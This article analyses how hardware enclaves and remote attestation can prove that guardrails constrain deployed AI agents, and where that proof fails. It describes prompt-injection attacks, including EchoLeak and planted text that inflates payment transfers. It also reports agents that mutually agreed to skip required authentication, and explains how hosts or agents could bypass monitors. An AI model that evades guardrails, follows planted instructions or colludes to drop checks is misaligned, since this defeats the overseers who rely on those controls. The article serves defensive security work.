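# How much assurance hardware enclaves give for constraining deployed AI agents

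## What an enclave protects, and from whom

A hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a computer where code can run beyond the reach of the machine's operating system and owner. Companies use enclaves to process sensitive data, such as medical images and cryptographic keys, on computers that belong to somebody else, a practice called confidential computing. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the research firm IDC, in which 18% had confidential computing in production and another 57% were piloting or testing it.

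AI agents have given enclaves a second possible use. An agent is a system built on a language model that plans over several steps, calls tools such as a search engine or a database, and acts with little human supervision. Developers surround agents with guardrails, which are programs that check an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and block those that break set rules. Customers and regulators usually have to trust the developer that the guardrails are switched on. If the guardrails ran in an enclave, outsiders could in principle check for themselves. How far they could rely on that check depends on what enclaves protect, and from whom.

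### Why a host's word is not enough

The host is the machine outside the enclave, together with its operating system, firmware, hypervisor (the software that creates and runs virtual machines) and whoever controls them. Suppose a program on a distant host reports which guardrail it is running. Whoever controls the host could have altered the program or the system underneath it, so the report is only as trustworthy as that person. Bursell gives an example in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*. He asks a colleague to run a program in a protected environment because he does not trust the colleague to leave it alone. The colleague says he has done so, but Bursell cannot rely on that answer because he already distrusts the colleague.

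Adding more software does not solve the problem, because every layer depends on the one below it and a lower layer can give a higher one false information. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that Bursell directs, therefore puts the starting point of trust in the silicon in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) and excludes designs that rely on software alone. Forough and colleagues apply the same reasoning to agents. Prompt filters, output classifiers and sandboxes all run in the software stack, so an operator who controls the hypervisor can bypass them silently.

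Cryptographic methods are an alternative. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer calculate on data that stays encrypted throughout. Forough and colleagues put the overhead of such methods at two to four orders of magnitude, too much for an interactive language model. The Confidential Computing Consortium also points out that a typical homomorphic scheme does not by itself show that the computer carried out the right operations. This limitation matters more for guardrails than for privacy.

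### What the hardware adds

First, an enclave adds isolation. The processor checks attempts to access the enclave's memory and blocks or neutralises those from outside, including from the operating system and the hypervisor, which can read everything on an ordinary machine.

Isolation inside the processor does not protect the memory chips, which sit elsewhere on the circuit board, so the processor also encrypts the data it stores there. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that the processor decrypts data on the way in with a key specific to that workload, works on it unencrypted, and encrypts it again on the way out. An attacker who cannot read the encrypted memory may still copy it and later put the old copy back, so that the program works from stale data. Preventing this requires freshness, a guarantee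 that data read from memory is the latest version written. Enclave designs differ in how well they provide it.

An enclave's measurement is a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the code and settings loaded into it at launch. Costan and Devadas stress in *Intel SGX Explained* that the untrusted host does the loading. The host can load any code, but different code produces a different hash. The host also sees the starting code, so secrets have to arrive after somebody has checked the hash.

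An enclave uses remote attestation to show a distant party its measurement and the state of its platform. That party must still trust the trusted computing base, which is the hardware, firmware and software that must be sound for a guarantee to hold. An enclave shrinks this base by removing the host's operating system, hypervisor and administrators, but the chip, the manufacturer's firmware and all the code inside the enclave remain part of it.

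### Remote attestation in four steps

Details vary between manufacturers, but the procedure has the same outline everywhere.

1. Measure. The platform hashes the code and settings as they go into the enclave.
2. Sign. Trusted hardware or firmware puts the measurement into a report, along with facts such as the processor model and firmware version, and signs the report with an attestation key. Whoever extracts this secret key can forge reports.
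3. Send. The host passes the report to the verifier, the party that will decide whether to trust the enclave. The verifier has normally supplied a random challenge beforehand, and the report must contain it, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. Check. The verifier traces the signature back to the manufacturer through a chain of certificates, compares the measurement with the value it expects, and looks at the firmware version and security settings.

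If everything matches, the verifier can open an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave and send secrets through it.

A valid report identifies the code but doesn't show that the code works well, since even an ineffective guardrail has a valid hash. The verifier also has to know which program the expected hash belongs to. To establish this, an outsider needs published source code and a build process that produces the same hash each time. ANSSI observes that unless the verifier compares the reported hash with the expected one, the signature shows only that some enclave produced the report, not that the code of interest is running in that enclave.

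The comparison can still miss things, because the host can add memory pages after launch that the measurement does not cover. The usual remedy is a chain in which the measured code verifies the next piece of software before starting it, and so on up to the application. ANSSI judged in October 2025 that customers could not verify this whole chain on any existing cloud offering of protected virtual machines, partly because the cloud provider supplies the first code to run and often does not release it for review. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use such a machine as evidence. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), the industry's own guidance, makes a milder version of this point. It describes a set of capabilities whose security benefit grows as customers build them more deeply into their systems. Switching on memory encryption without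 ever checking a report falls at the low end of that range.

### The designs that recur

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect the sensitive part of a program, which the developer separates from the rest and puts in an enclave. The processor reserves a region of memory and blocks the operating system, the hypervisor and attached devices from accessing it, though the operating system still decides when the enclave runs and which memory pages it gets. The user has to trust Intel's processor and firmware, plus the code in the enclave. This code can be small enough to review easily, but ANSSI notes that many developers put a whole application and a compatibility layer in the enclave and lose that advantage. SGX's threat model excludes physical attacks. Costan and Devadas, who analysed the first version of SGX, concluded that a careful developer "cannot in good conscience rely on SGX"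 for secure remote computation. Intel has since revised the design and now offers it only on server chips.

AMD's SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so existing software runs without a rewrite. The result is called a confidential virtual machine. AMD's first two versions, from 2016 and 2017, assumed that the hypervisor might have bugs but was not malicious. SEV-SNP, which AMD (2020) described in a white paper, assumes a malicious hypervisor. Its central guarantee is memory integrity, meaning that a virtual machine reading a private page of memory gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. To enforce this, the processor keeps a table of who owns each page and lets only the owner write to that page. The user has to trust AMD's chip, AMD's security processor and everything inside the virtual machine. AMD excludes attacks on the memory bus while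 the machine is running. It also leaves programmers to deal with most side channels, which leak secrets through timing, caches, power or memory traffic. According to *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024), Microsoft Azure, AWS and Google Cloud all use the technology.

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), like AMD's design, protect a whole virtual machine. The Linux kernel documentation covers the two designs together because both aim to protect the virtual machine's memory and processor state, restrict the interrupts that the host can inject, and control how the host maps memory. The user must trust Intel's chip and firmware and everything in the virtual machine. As with SGX, Intel does not undertake to stop physical or supply-chain attacks.

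Arm TrustZone, which is common on phones and embedded devices, divides the processor into two "worlds", a normal one for the main operating system and apps and a secure one for sensitive functions. NCC Group's *Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX)* contrasts this single secure world with the many separate enclaves that one SGX processor can hold. The user trusts the chip, the device maker and the software in the secure world. TrustZone does not itself provide remote attestation, so a remote party needs another mechanism to get proof of what a device is running. ANSSI leaves TrustZone out of its discussion of secure remote execution for this reason.

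With Nitro Enclaves, the cloud provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is itself inside the trusted computing base. A customer creates the enclave from part of a rented virtual server, called the parent instance. The enclave has no persistent storage or outside network connection, only a local socket to the parent. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* explains that the Nitro hypervisor signs the attestation document, whereas the Intel and AMD designs treat the hypervisor as untrusted. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, therefore tells customers to count AWS as a central point of trust in their threat model. AWS says its staff have no mechanism for reaching customers' virtual servers, and cites published design papers, a 2023 review by NCC Group and a commitment in its service terms (AWS 2026). This is respectable evidence about how AWS behaves,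 but attestation adds nothing to that evidence for a verifier who worries about AWS itself or about a government that can compel it.

### Confidentiality, integrity and confinement

Discussions of enclaves often use "secure" for three different properties. An agent that answers patients' emails for a hospital, running in an enclave along with its guardrail, illustrates all three. Confidentiality means that the host cannot read the patients' records in memory. Integrity means that the host cannot alter those records or swap the guardrail for a weaker one. Confinement restricts the agent instead of the host. The agent can affect the outside world only as the rules allow, so it cannot, for example, email the records to a stranger.

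Engineers built enclaves for the first two. The consortium's definition requires data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity, but doesn't limit what the code inside may do. AMD treats the virtual machine as fully trusted. Accordingly, under SEV-SNP the virtual machine itself marks each page of memory as private or shared and puts outgoing data on the shared pages, so the software inside controls what leaves.

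Enclaves retain some of the confinement that ordinary virtualisation provides. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can always take back the processor or shut a virtual machine down without its cooperation, and the parent of a Nitro enclave can stop relaying its messages. But these controls belong to the host, the party that the enclave is designed to keep out. Memory encryption can also hinder oversight, because a host that tried to inspect a misbehaving agent's memory would see only encrypted data. Confinement therefore has to come from the guardrail's own code and from its position between the agent and the outside world. The hardware can keep the host from tampering with that code but can't ensure that the code is adequate.

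### Four adversaries

ANSSI sorts attackers into other tenants on the same machine, malicious administrators, people with physical access, and manufacturers or those who can compromise their supply chain. This list suits a customer who wrote the software in the enclave and wants to protect it. With AI agents, people may distrust the software itself or whoever wrote it, so a different division is more useful here.

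**A developer who misstates the safety measures** tells customers that a guardrail is running when it is switched off or has been replaced by an older or weaker version. The relevant protection is attestation rather than memory encryption. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a design in which the enclave measures a public guardrail, the developer's agent enters as a private input, and the user checks the signed report. The developer can still deceive the user without breaking any hardware, by getting them to accept the wrong hash or to believe that the guardrail does more than it does. A developer who owns the server also has the powers of a host operator.

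**A host operator with full software control** could be a rogue administrator at a cloud company or an intruder with the same privileges. The operator controls the hypervisor, firmware and operating system, and can interrupt the enclave at chosen moments or feed it false input. Ordinary software is unprepared for this. Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* explains that the Linux threat model traditionally had attackers coming from user programs and a limited set of external interfaces, and that confidential computing adds new lines of attack. SEV-SNP and TDX are designed to stop such an operator, and ANSSI calls confidential computing the only hardware-based protection on the market that addresses this threat. But the agency finds it too weak against targeted, active attacks by a hostile administrator, and advises customers who fear such attacks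 from their provider not to use that provider.

These designs also don't guarantee availability, because the host can always decline to run the enclave. An attestation report can therefore show that a guardrail ran, but it can't force anyone to run it. The report constrains an agent only if an outside party, such as a customer or a payment service, refuses to deal with agents that lack one.

**A well-resourced adversary with physical access, legal power or supply-chain reach.** The standard example is a state. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defines security levels SL1 to SL5 by the class of attacker each should thwart. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses these classes.

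| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working opportunistically |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders, who have less money and more access |
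| OC4 | 100, with mixed skills | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND's benchmarks first include confidential computing at SL4, as one measure among many in a system that should have four independent layers of security. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that it was a strategic next step, but RAND considered it not yet ready for production in mid-2024. RAND also judged SL5 unachievable at the time. It designed the scale for the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and excluded model integrity. A system that keeps weights secret at SL4 may therefore still fail to prove which guardrail it ran. RAND also defines its attacker classes more by people, time and money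 than by access. The owner of a data centre can open a server without spending anything, so a physical attack that would be hard for an outsider may be easy for the host.

Sources disagree about how much physical protection enclaves promise. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a vendor's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The consortium counts monitoring of the memory bus among the basic attacks that confidential computing should address. But ANSSI reports that chip manufacturers explicitly exclude physical attacks, and AMD's response to one such attack supports this. When researchers reported an attack on SEV-SNP that needs physical access to the motherboard, AMD announced no plan for a fix in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, saying that the attack lay outside the published threat model. A state may not need to open the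 machine at all. ANSSI's last class of attackers includes those who can coerce suppliers, and if a manufacturer hands over the keys stored in its chips, checks that rely on those keys can no longer be trusted.

**The agent itself.** The other three adversaries attack the enclave or the claims made about it, but an agent may be running inside the enclave with legitimate access to data and tools. It might pursue a goal that its developer did not intend, or follow instructions that an outsider has planted in a document it reads (prompt injection). Forough and colleagues describe the EchoLeak exploit of 2025, in which a single malicious email could cause Microsoft's Copilot assistant to send out sensitive data without any action by the user. The attack did not require access to the host. An enclave around Copilot would have run the same code on the same email with the same permissions, and its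 attestation report would have been valid.

Running the guardrail in the same enclave as the agent also leaves no hardware boundary between them, so the enclave won't stop an agent that finds a flaw in the guardrail. Trail of Bits advises treating a Nitro enclave as a single trust zone: if one component is compromised, all of them should be considered compromised.

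## How an agent's guardrail is run inside an enclave

Xisen Jin and colleagues at Sahara AI and the University of Southern California built one of the few working systems for making a guardrail checkable, described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. The paper considers an agent that a developer offers as an online service, such as a Telegram bot. The developer keeps the agent's prompts and code private because they are commercially valuable, and tells users that a well-known open-source guardrail checks what the agent does. Users want proof of that, but the developer will not let them inspect the agent.

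### The proof, step by step

The developer promises that the guardrail *g* moderated the private agent *A*'s intermediate steps and final answer. In symbols, *r* = *g*(*x*, *A*), where *x* is the user's request and *r* is the response. The system produces evidence for that promise as follows.

1. Wrap. The developer packs *g* and its settings into a public program *f*. In the AWS version, *f* is a complete enclave image with a small Linux kernel, software libraries and a start-up script.
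2. Measure. The platform loads *f* into a Nitro enclave and hashes it, which gives the measurement *m*. Anyone can build *f* from the published source and work out what *m* should be.
3. Load the agent. Only now does the developer send in *A*, as a secret input. Because *A* arrives after the measurement, it does not affect *m* and can stay private.
4. Mediate. *f* starts a small server inside the enclave and makes it the agent's only route to a language model. Inputs, tool calls and outputs all pass through this server, which applies *g*.
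5. Commit. *f* hashes the request and the response together, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), and obtains a signed attestation report that contains both *m* and *d*.

The user then makes the usual checks that the signature traces back to AWS and that *m* matches the published *f*. This design adds a third check, that *d* matches the hash of the request and response the user has.

The check on *d* depends on the check on *m*. The platform will sign any data the enclave gives it, so *d* alone could be the hash of anything. But *m* identifies *f*, and *f*'s public source shows how it computes *d*.

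The Telegram demonstration uses a simpler version, in which the hash covers the response but not the user's request. The agent gets a report by calling an "attestation skill". In the example conversation, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token and receives a cautious answer with a report. The report shows that the answer came through the guardrail, but not which question it answered. Jin and colleagues allow this variant where tying the answer to the request is unnecessary. For financial advice it seems necessary, because whether "yes, that is safe" is good advice depends on the question.

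### What the tests measured

The team ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and send messages on its owner's behalf, with GPT-5.1 as the underlying model. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100 trials and the response in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should have. These trials show that the team connected the hashing and signing correctly, but they did not test whether anyone could break the enclave or fool the guardrail.

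Running inside the enclave made guardrail checks and response generation take 25% to 38% longer, because the data had to pass through extra encryption and network proxies. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, an average response took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing a report added about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw, mainly because a Nitro enclave has to hold the whole guardrail runtime in memory. The difference is roughly $130 a month, which a business could easily afford.

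The guardrail's accuracy is a bigger problem. Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught only 54% of the unsafe items in the test, and 41% of the items it flagged were safe. Loki, a fact-checking tool the team also tried, caught 81% of the non-factual items. So a user with a flawless proof that Llama Guard 3 checked an answer still cannot be sure the answer is safe.

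The measured program also excluded some of the services it depended on. GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard 3 ran on outside servers, and Loki relied on web searches. The team reached Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers. A report from this set-up can prove that *f* sent the text to OpenRouter and acted on the reply, but not which model wrote the reply. *f* can use certificate checks to confirm that it has reached the genuine service, and Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust that service.

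Other researchers are working on this gap. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes putting such routers into enclaves of their own, and *AI Identity* (2026) describes SVIP, a technique for showing that a specific model produced a specific output. Running the guard model inside the guardrail's own enclave would be a more direct solution, but without a graphics processor (GPU) even a small language model is very slow.

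Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their proof as proof of safety. They worry about the guardrail's ordinary errors and about developers who deliberately try to defeat it. The guardrail must be open source for users to recompute *m*, so a malicious developer can study its code and work out how to get harmful output past it. Their example is a financial news agent that misleads its readers while presenting valid proofs.

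The private agent is another weak point. If *f* has a flaw that lets *A* run commands inside the enclave, *A* can bypass *g* without changing *m*. The team suggests allowing the developer to load only prompts and other non-executable text late. That would remove much of the danger, but developers whose agents include private code would have to publish that code as part of *f* or do without the proof.

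### From evidence to enforcement

A report is only evidence that a check ran, so the developer can still run a second copy of the agent without *f*. A Telegram user can ignore advice that comes without a report, but someone who receives a fraudulent email from the second copy has no chance to ask for a report.

To enforce the guardrail, someone has to withhold something the agent needs until the guardrail is in place. Credentials are the obvious choice, because agents act on the world through passwords, access tokens and signing keys. Forough and colleagues include releasing secrets and authorising tool access among the decisions a verifier can base on an attestation report. In a typical exchange, the enclave generates a new key pair and includes the public key in its report. The credential's issuer checks the report and encrypts the credential with that key. Only the enclave holds the private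 key, so the host can pass along the encrypted credential but can't use it.

Keeping the credential in the enclave works only if no other copy exists. A developer who obtains an access token and then loads it into the enclave still has the token, and can call the service directly without the guardrail. The issuer therefore has to create the credential for the enclave, or the enclave has to generate the key itself. The service must also refuse other credentials that would allow the same action.

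An analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, cited in *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), found that 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, which generally work for whoever holds them, from any machine. Ganesan proposes keeping the keys in a separate program that signs requests for the agent and never gives the model a key. A person signs a mandate that lists the permitted services and actions, an expiry date and the actions that need fresh approval. The program checks each request against the mandate, and the receiving service checks it again. In the cloud, a key service releases keys only to an environment whose measurement matches the expected value, and each credential lasts for one task. Ganesan has not built a full implementation.

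*Trusted Identities for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for phone companies, in which a gateway checks an attestation token before an agent may use an identity stored in a SIM profile. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) comes with released code for a proxy that sits in front of existing agents and compares their model, tools and system prompt with an approved configuration. If the proxy's operator isn't trusted, the proxy needs to run in an enclave too, just as the guardrail does.

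Developers also need to run these checks in ordinary deterministic code rather than leave them to the agents' judgement. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes an evaluation by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents had a policy of authenticating each other. In one run, the agents agreed to skip authentication in one direction, apparently because the language models treated the policy as negotiable.

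### A payment agent with a spending limit

Suppose a small company has an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. It may pay up to $500 at a time and $2,000 a day, and only to suppliers on a list. These rules are part of *f*. When the enclave starts, it generates a signing key and sends the bank a report containing *m* and the public half of the key. The bank has reviewed *f*'s source code, so it knows which *m* to expect. It registers the key and then accepts automated payments from the account only with that key's signature. When the agent reads an invoice and requests a transfer, *f* checks the amount, the payee and the day's total before it signs or refuses.

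*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack that fits this case. A user asks an agent to transfer $125 to a seller, but text planted by an attacker tells the agent to add 1,000 to every transfer. Under the company's rules, *f* would refuse to sign for $1,125. If the planted text had said to add 300, *f* would have signed for $425, because the limit caps the loss without detecting the deception. The paper's own policy addresses this by asking the user to confirm each transfer. In another of the paper's tests, planted text tells an agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs, and a cap on the number of purchases blocks the second guitar.

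The daily total is harder to enforce than the limit on each payment, because *f* has to store it between payments. Keeping the total on the host's disk raises the freshness problem again, since the host could restart the enclave with an older copy or start two enclaves that each count from zero. Ganesan proposes that every signed request carry a counter that only increases, so that the receiving service can detect a cloned or rewound signer. The bank could also keep the total itself.

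The bank could enforce all three of these rules without an enclave, and for such a simple case it probably should. An enclave is more useful when a rule depends on information the bank doesn't have, such as whether an invoice matches an order in the company's private records.

With the enclave in place, a valid report and a signed payment request give the bank the following.

| The bank learns | The bank does not learn |
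|---|---|
| An enclave loaded the published *f*, including the spending rules | Whether the rules are sensible, or whether *f* has a bug |
| The signing key belongs to that enclave | Whether the company can pay in some other way, such as from an account at another bank |
| *f* approved this amount and this payee | Whether the invoice was genuine, or whether planted text prompted the request |
| Which firmware version and security settings the platform reported | Whether somebody has extracted an attestation key and forged the report |
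| Some agent inside the enclave asked for the payment | Which agent or model it was, and why it asked |

The bank gets a lot of assurance from the first row because a spending limit is simple. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that attesting to code amounts to attesting to behaviour when the code is fixed and its execution is deterministic, and that AI agents fail this condition. A spending limit meets it, so the bank can read a few lines of arithmetic and know what *f* will do with any request. If the guardrail were Llama Guard 3, the bank could know exactly which program ran but would still have to test it to estimate what gets through. Attestation is therefore worth much more for strict rules than for learned classifiers.

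### Separating the guardrail from the agent

In the Nitro design, the agent and the guardrail share one enclave, so only software separates them. Bodea and colleagues designed Omega to put a hardware boundary between them. Its core, the Trusted Agent Platform, runs many agents inside a single confidential virtual machine. AMD's SEV-SNP can divide such a machine into privilege levels and restrict which memory each level can access. In Omega, a small monitor runs at the highest level. The platform runs at the next level, along with an orchestrator that launches agents and checks their calls. The agents and the language model run at the lowest level.

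An agent in Omega has no network access of its own. To call a tool or contact another agent, it sends a message to the orchestrator, which checks the message against a policy and either forwards it or returns an error. The agent cannot read or change the policy. A policy can restrict which server and function the agent calls, the arguments it passes and the number of calls it makes.

Omega's attestation reports cover more than the Nitro design's. They include the model, any fine-tuning, the agent's code, the policy, the user's request and the result. The team used Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols, to prove that a user who accepts a report has a result from a genuine Omega instance. The proof assumes the underlying hardware attestation is sound.

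The team tried five kinds of attack with 20 prompts each, using dummy tools. Without policies, the attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the kind, and with policies none did. The researchers wrote both the attacks and a policy to stop each one, so the result shows that the engine enforces its rules, but not that users would think of the right rules beforehand. The result for the money-transfer attack also assumes that the user notices the wrong amount when asked to confirm.

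Blocking the harmful call only partly restored the agent's usefulness. The best of the three models made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts under normal conditions, 71% with planted text in its context, and 81% with both the planted text and the policy. The weakest did so for 76%, 18% and 27%. Checking a policy took about 40 milliseconds, compared with roughly 1.7 seconds for a model call.

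The prototype ran on real SEV-SNP hardware with an Nvidia H100 GPU, but it lacked the isolation between privilege levels, and the team evaluated it without the trusted boot process. They measured how long the processor takes to switch levels and estimated that the isolation would add at most 0.03% to running time. The policy engine has therefore been built and tested, but the hardware boundary between agent and guardrail, the main advantage over the Nitro design, exists only as a design with a low estimated overhead.

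*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) builds a hardware-style separation for a different purpose. It is designed for an agent on a phone or similar device, where one company supplies the agent's code, another the model and others the apps it uses. These companies don't trust each other or the device's operating system. AgenTEE gives each component its own confidential virtual machine, using Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), a newer technology than TrustZone. Each machine starts from a public image and sends its owner an attestation report before the owner sends it any private code, prompts or model weights. The components exchange messages through shared memory that the operating system cannot read.

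This arrangement added less than 5.15% to response times compared with ordinary processes on the same device. No CCA hardware was on sale, so the measurements come from a prototype implementation on a small development board. A chatbot query with a GPT-2 model took 98 seconds, compared with 93 as an ordinary process. Because both times are so slow, the percentage is more informative than the absolute times.

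AgenTEE protects the companies' secrets and assumes that the user trusts the device, but it has no separate guardrail. A developer could use the same method to run a guardrail in its own virtual machine, and the measured overhead suggests that this would be practical. Hardware would then still separate the guardrail from an agent that had taken over the agent's own virtual machine.

### Attesting to the model or to behaviour

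A verifier may care more about whether the model has passed a safety test than about a filter on each answer. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where a model provider won't reveal its weights and an auditor won't reveal its test questions. Both encrypt their material for an enclave, using the kind of key exchange described above. The enclave runs the test and publishes a report that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. When a user later sends a prompt, an enclave confirms that it has loaded the audited model and returns a report linking the prompt, the answer and the score. This stops the provider from passing the audit with one model and secretly serving another.

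If a provider's model is too large for the enclave, the provider can have an enclave compress it, certify where the compressed copy came from, and audit the copy. If the provider then deploys the full model, the user's audit score is for the compressed copy, which only approximates the deployed model.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks through a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The model produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second in the enclave, against 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a comparable ordinary processor and $0.12 on the GPU, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 matches the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost to the GPU's. Most of the overhead came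 from running without a GPU, and the team expects it to be as low as five times with GPUs that support confidential computing.

They also suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that each party can rely on whichever it trusts. This strengthens the evidence but weakens confidentiality, because a single broken enclave is enough to leak the model or the test questions. The same trade-off would apply to guardrails. The guardrail itself is public, but the developer's private agent would be exposed in more places.

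An audit score measures how a model did on a benchmark, not what it will do once a developer has given it tools and somebody has sent it a malicious email. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest fixing an agent's tools at the start of a session and including them in the measurement, so that a verifier could at least see which tools the agent can use. They call the idea speculative and note that an agent might combine several legitimate tools to steal data in a way that nobody who approved the individual tools had foreseen.

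*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that instead attests to what the agent does. It is designed for supercomputing clusters, where an agent usually inherits all of its user's permissions. Each job gets a signed profile listing the files, network addresses, tools and data volumes the task needs. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records the agent's file accesses, network connections and program launches, and by default sends signed evidence to a central verifier every second. If the evidence shows activity outside the profile, AEGIS can slow the job down, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it or kill it.

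In its developers' tests, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in each of three trials, after a median of about half a second, and raised no false alarms on six harmless workflows containing 42 actions. The delay was about half a second because each attack began midway through a one-second reporting window. Typically, between 50 and 519 bytes left the system before detection, which is very little data but enough for a password or a cryptographic key. In the payment example, half a second would be too late, because the transfer would already have gone through. This kind of monitoring can limit a long-running theft of data, but an action that is harmful in a single step needs a guardrail that checks it beforehand.

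AEGIS uses the vocabulary of attestation but has no enclave. Its guarantees depend on nobody having tampered with the kernel, the evidence collector on each machine or the job scheduler. That assumption is reasonable for a research centre watching for hijacked agents on its own computers, but it gives an outsider no protection against the centre itself, whose administrators control the kernel and could alter the evidence before the monitor signs it.

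## Secrets that leak through the processor: SGX and after

The processor stops the kernel, the core of the operating system, from reading an enclave's memory. But the enclave runs on the same processor as the kernel and leaves traces there that the kernel can observe. Since 2015, researchers have repeatedly used such traces to recover secrets from enclaves, including the attestation keys that make a guardrail proof believable.

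### Why isolation rules don't stop leaks

A cache is a small, fast store inside the processor that holds recently used data. Suppose an enclave encrypts a message using a lookup table, and the secret key determines which entries it reads. Each read brings part of the table into the cache and pushes other data out. The operating system can't read the table, but it can time reads of its own data to see which data is no longer in the cache. From this it can infer which entries the enclave used, and after enough repetitions it can work out the key. The attack breaks no access rule, because the enclave and the operating system each read only their own memory.

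Other shared parts of the processor leak in similar ways. Branch predictors guess which way a program will go next so that the processor can start work early, and they retain traces of the program's past decisions. Power consumption varies slightly with the data being processed, and many processors have a built-in meter that software can read. AMD describes PowerHooK, an attack that uses such readings to recover bytes of an encryption key from virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP. AMD considers it another way to exploit known vulnerabilities.

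A hostile operating system can also collect these traces much more easily than an ordinary program can, because it decides when the enclave runs and can interrupt it at will. Attackers can use those interrupts to advance an enclave one instruction at a time, according to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues. One such attack, CopyCat, recovered a signing key from a single run by counting instructions.

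Developers can prevent many of these leaks with constant-time code, which takes the same steps and accesses the same memory whatever the secret is. Van Schaik and colleagues note that this usually works only for specific cryptographic routines. Other programs need more general techniques, such as oblivious RAM, which hides which data a program accesses. A guardrail that parses emails and tool calls makes decisions based on their content, so its developer could protect its signing routine with constant-time code but would struggle to protect everything else.

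Careful programming gives much less protection against transient-execution attacks. To save time, a processor runs some instructions before it knows whether they are needed or allowed, and discards the results if they are not. On flawed chips, those instructions can briefly use data that the program isn't allowed to access. Traces of that data remain in the cache after the processor discards the results, and an attacker can detect them. The manufacturer generally has to fix these flaws by updating the microcode, the processor's low-level control code.

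### The SGX record from 2015 to 2023

The earliest major result exploited the operating system's management of memory. When an enclave needs a page of memory that isn't available, the processor notifies the operating system through a page fault. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin showed that a hostile operating system could provoke these faults and learn from their order what a program was doing. Their "controlled-channel attack" recovered complete text documents and the outlines of images from a single run. It defeated confidentiality even though the access rules worked as designed, so Intel had no simple bug to patch. Developers had to restructure their code or use research defences such as T-SGX, which hides the faults from the operating system.

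Foreshadow was more serious. It used transient execution to read enclave memory through the processor's innermost cache, and it extracted the machine's private attestation key. Its discoverers reported it to Intel in January 2018, and it became public that August. *Foreshadow* explains that one compromised machine was enough to cast doubt on every SGX report, because SGX's privacy features prevented anyone from linking a report to the machine that signed it, so a verifier could not ignore just the reports from that machine.

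eWeek reported Intel's statement that it had released microcode earlier in the year and that matching updates for operating systems and hypervisors were now available. The microcode mattered most to a remote verifier, because an enclave can't rely on updates to an operating system that may be hostile.

Plundervolt, disclosed in December 2019, broke the integrity of enclaves as well as their confidentiality. Intel processors let privileged software adjust their voltage, which some owners did to reduce heat and save power. Plundervolt showed that setting the voltage too low could make the processor miscalculate inside an enclave. The researchers recovered encryption keys from the faulty results and also made correct programs access the wrong memory. Intel's updates let computer makers lock the voltage control and let verifiers check whether it was locked, but owners of locked machines could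 no longer use it to reduce heat and save power.

In June 2020 another attack, SGAxe, extracted attestation keys by exploiting a flaw called CacheOut, for which Intel had sent microcode to computer makers that January. The Hacker News (2020) reported that, according to the researchers, an attacker could trivially recover any secret sent to SGX-based copy protection. New microcode could not undo the theft of a key, so Intel also planned to invalidate all the attestation keys it had previously signed, a process it calls trusted computing base recovery.

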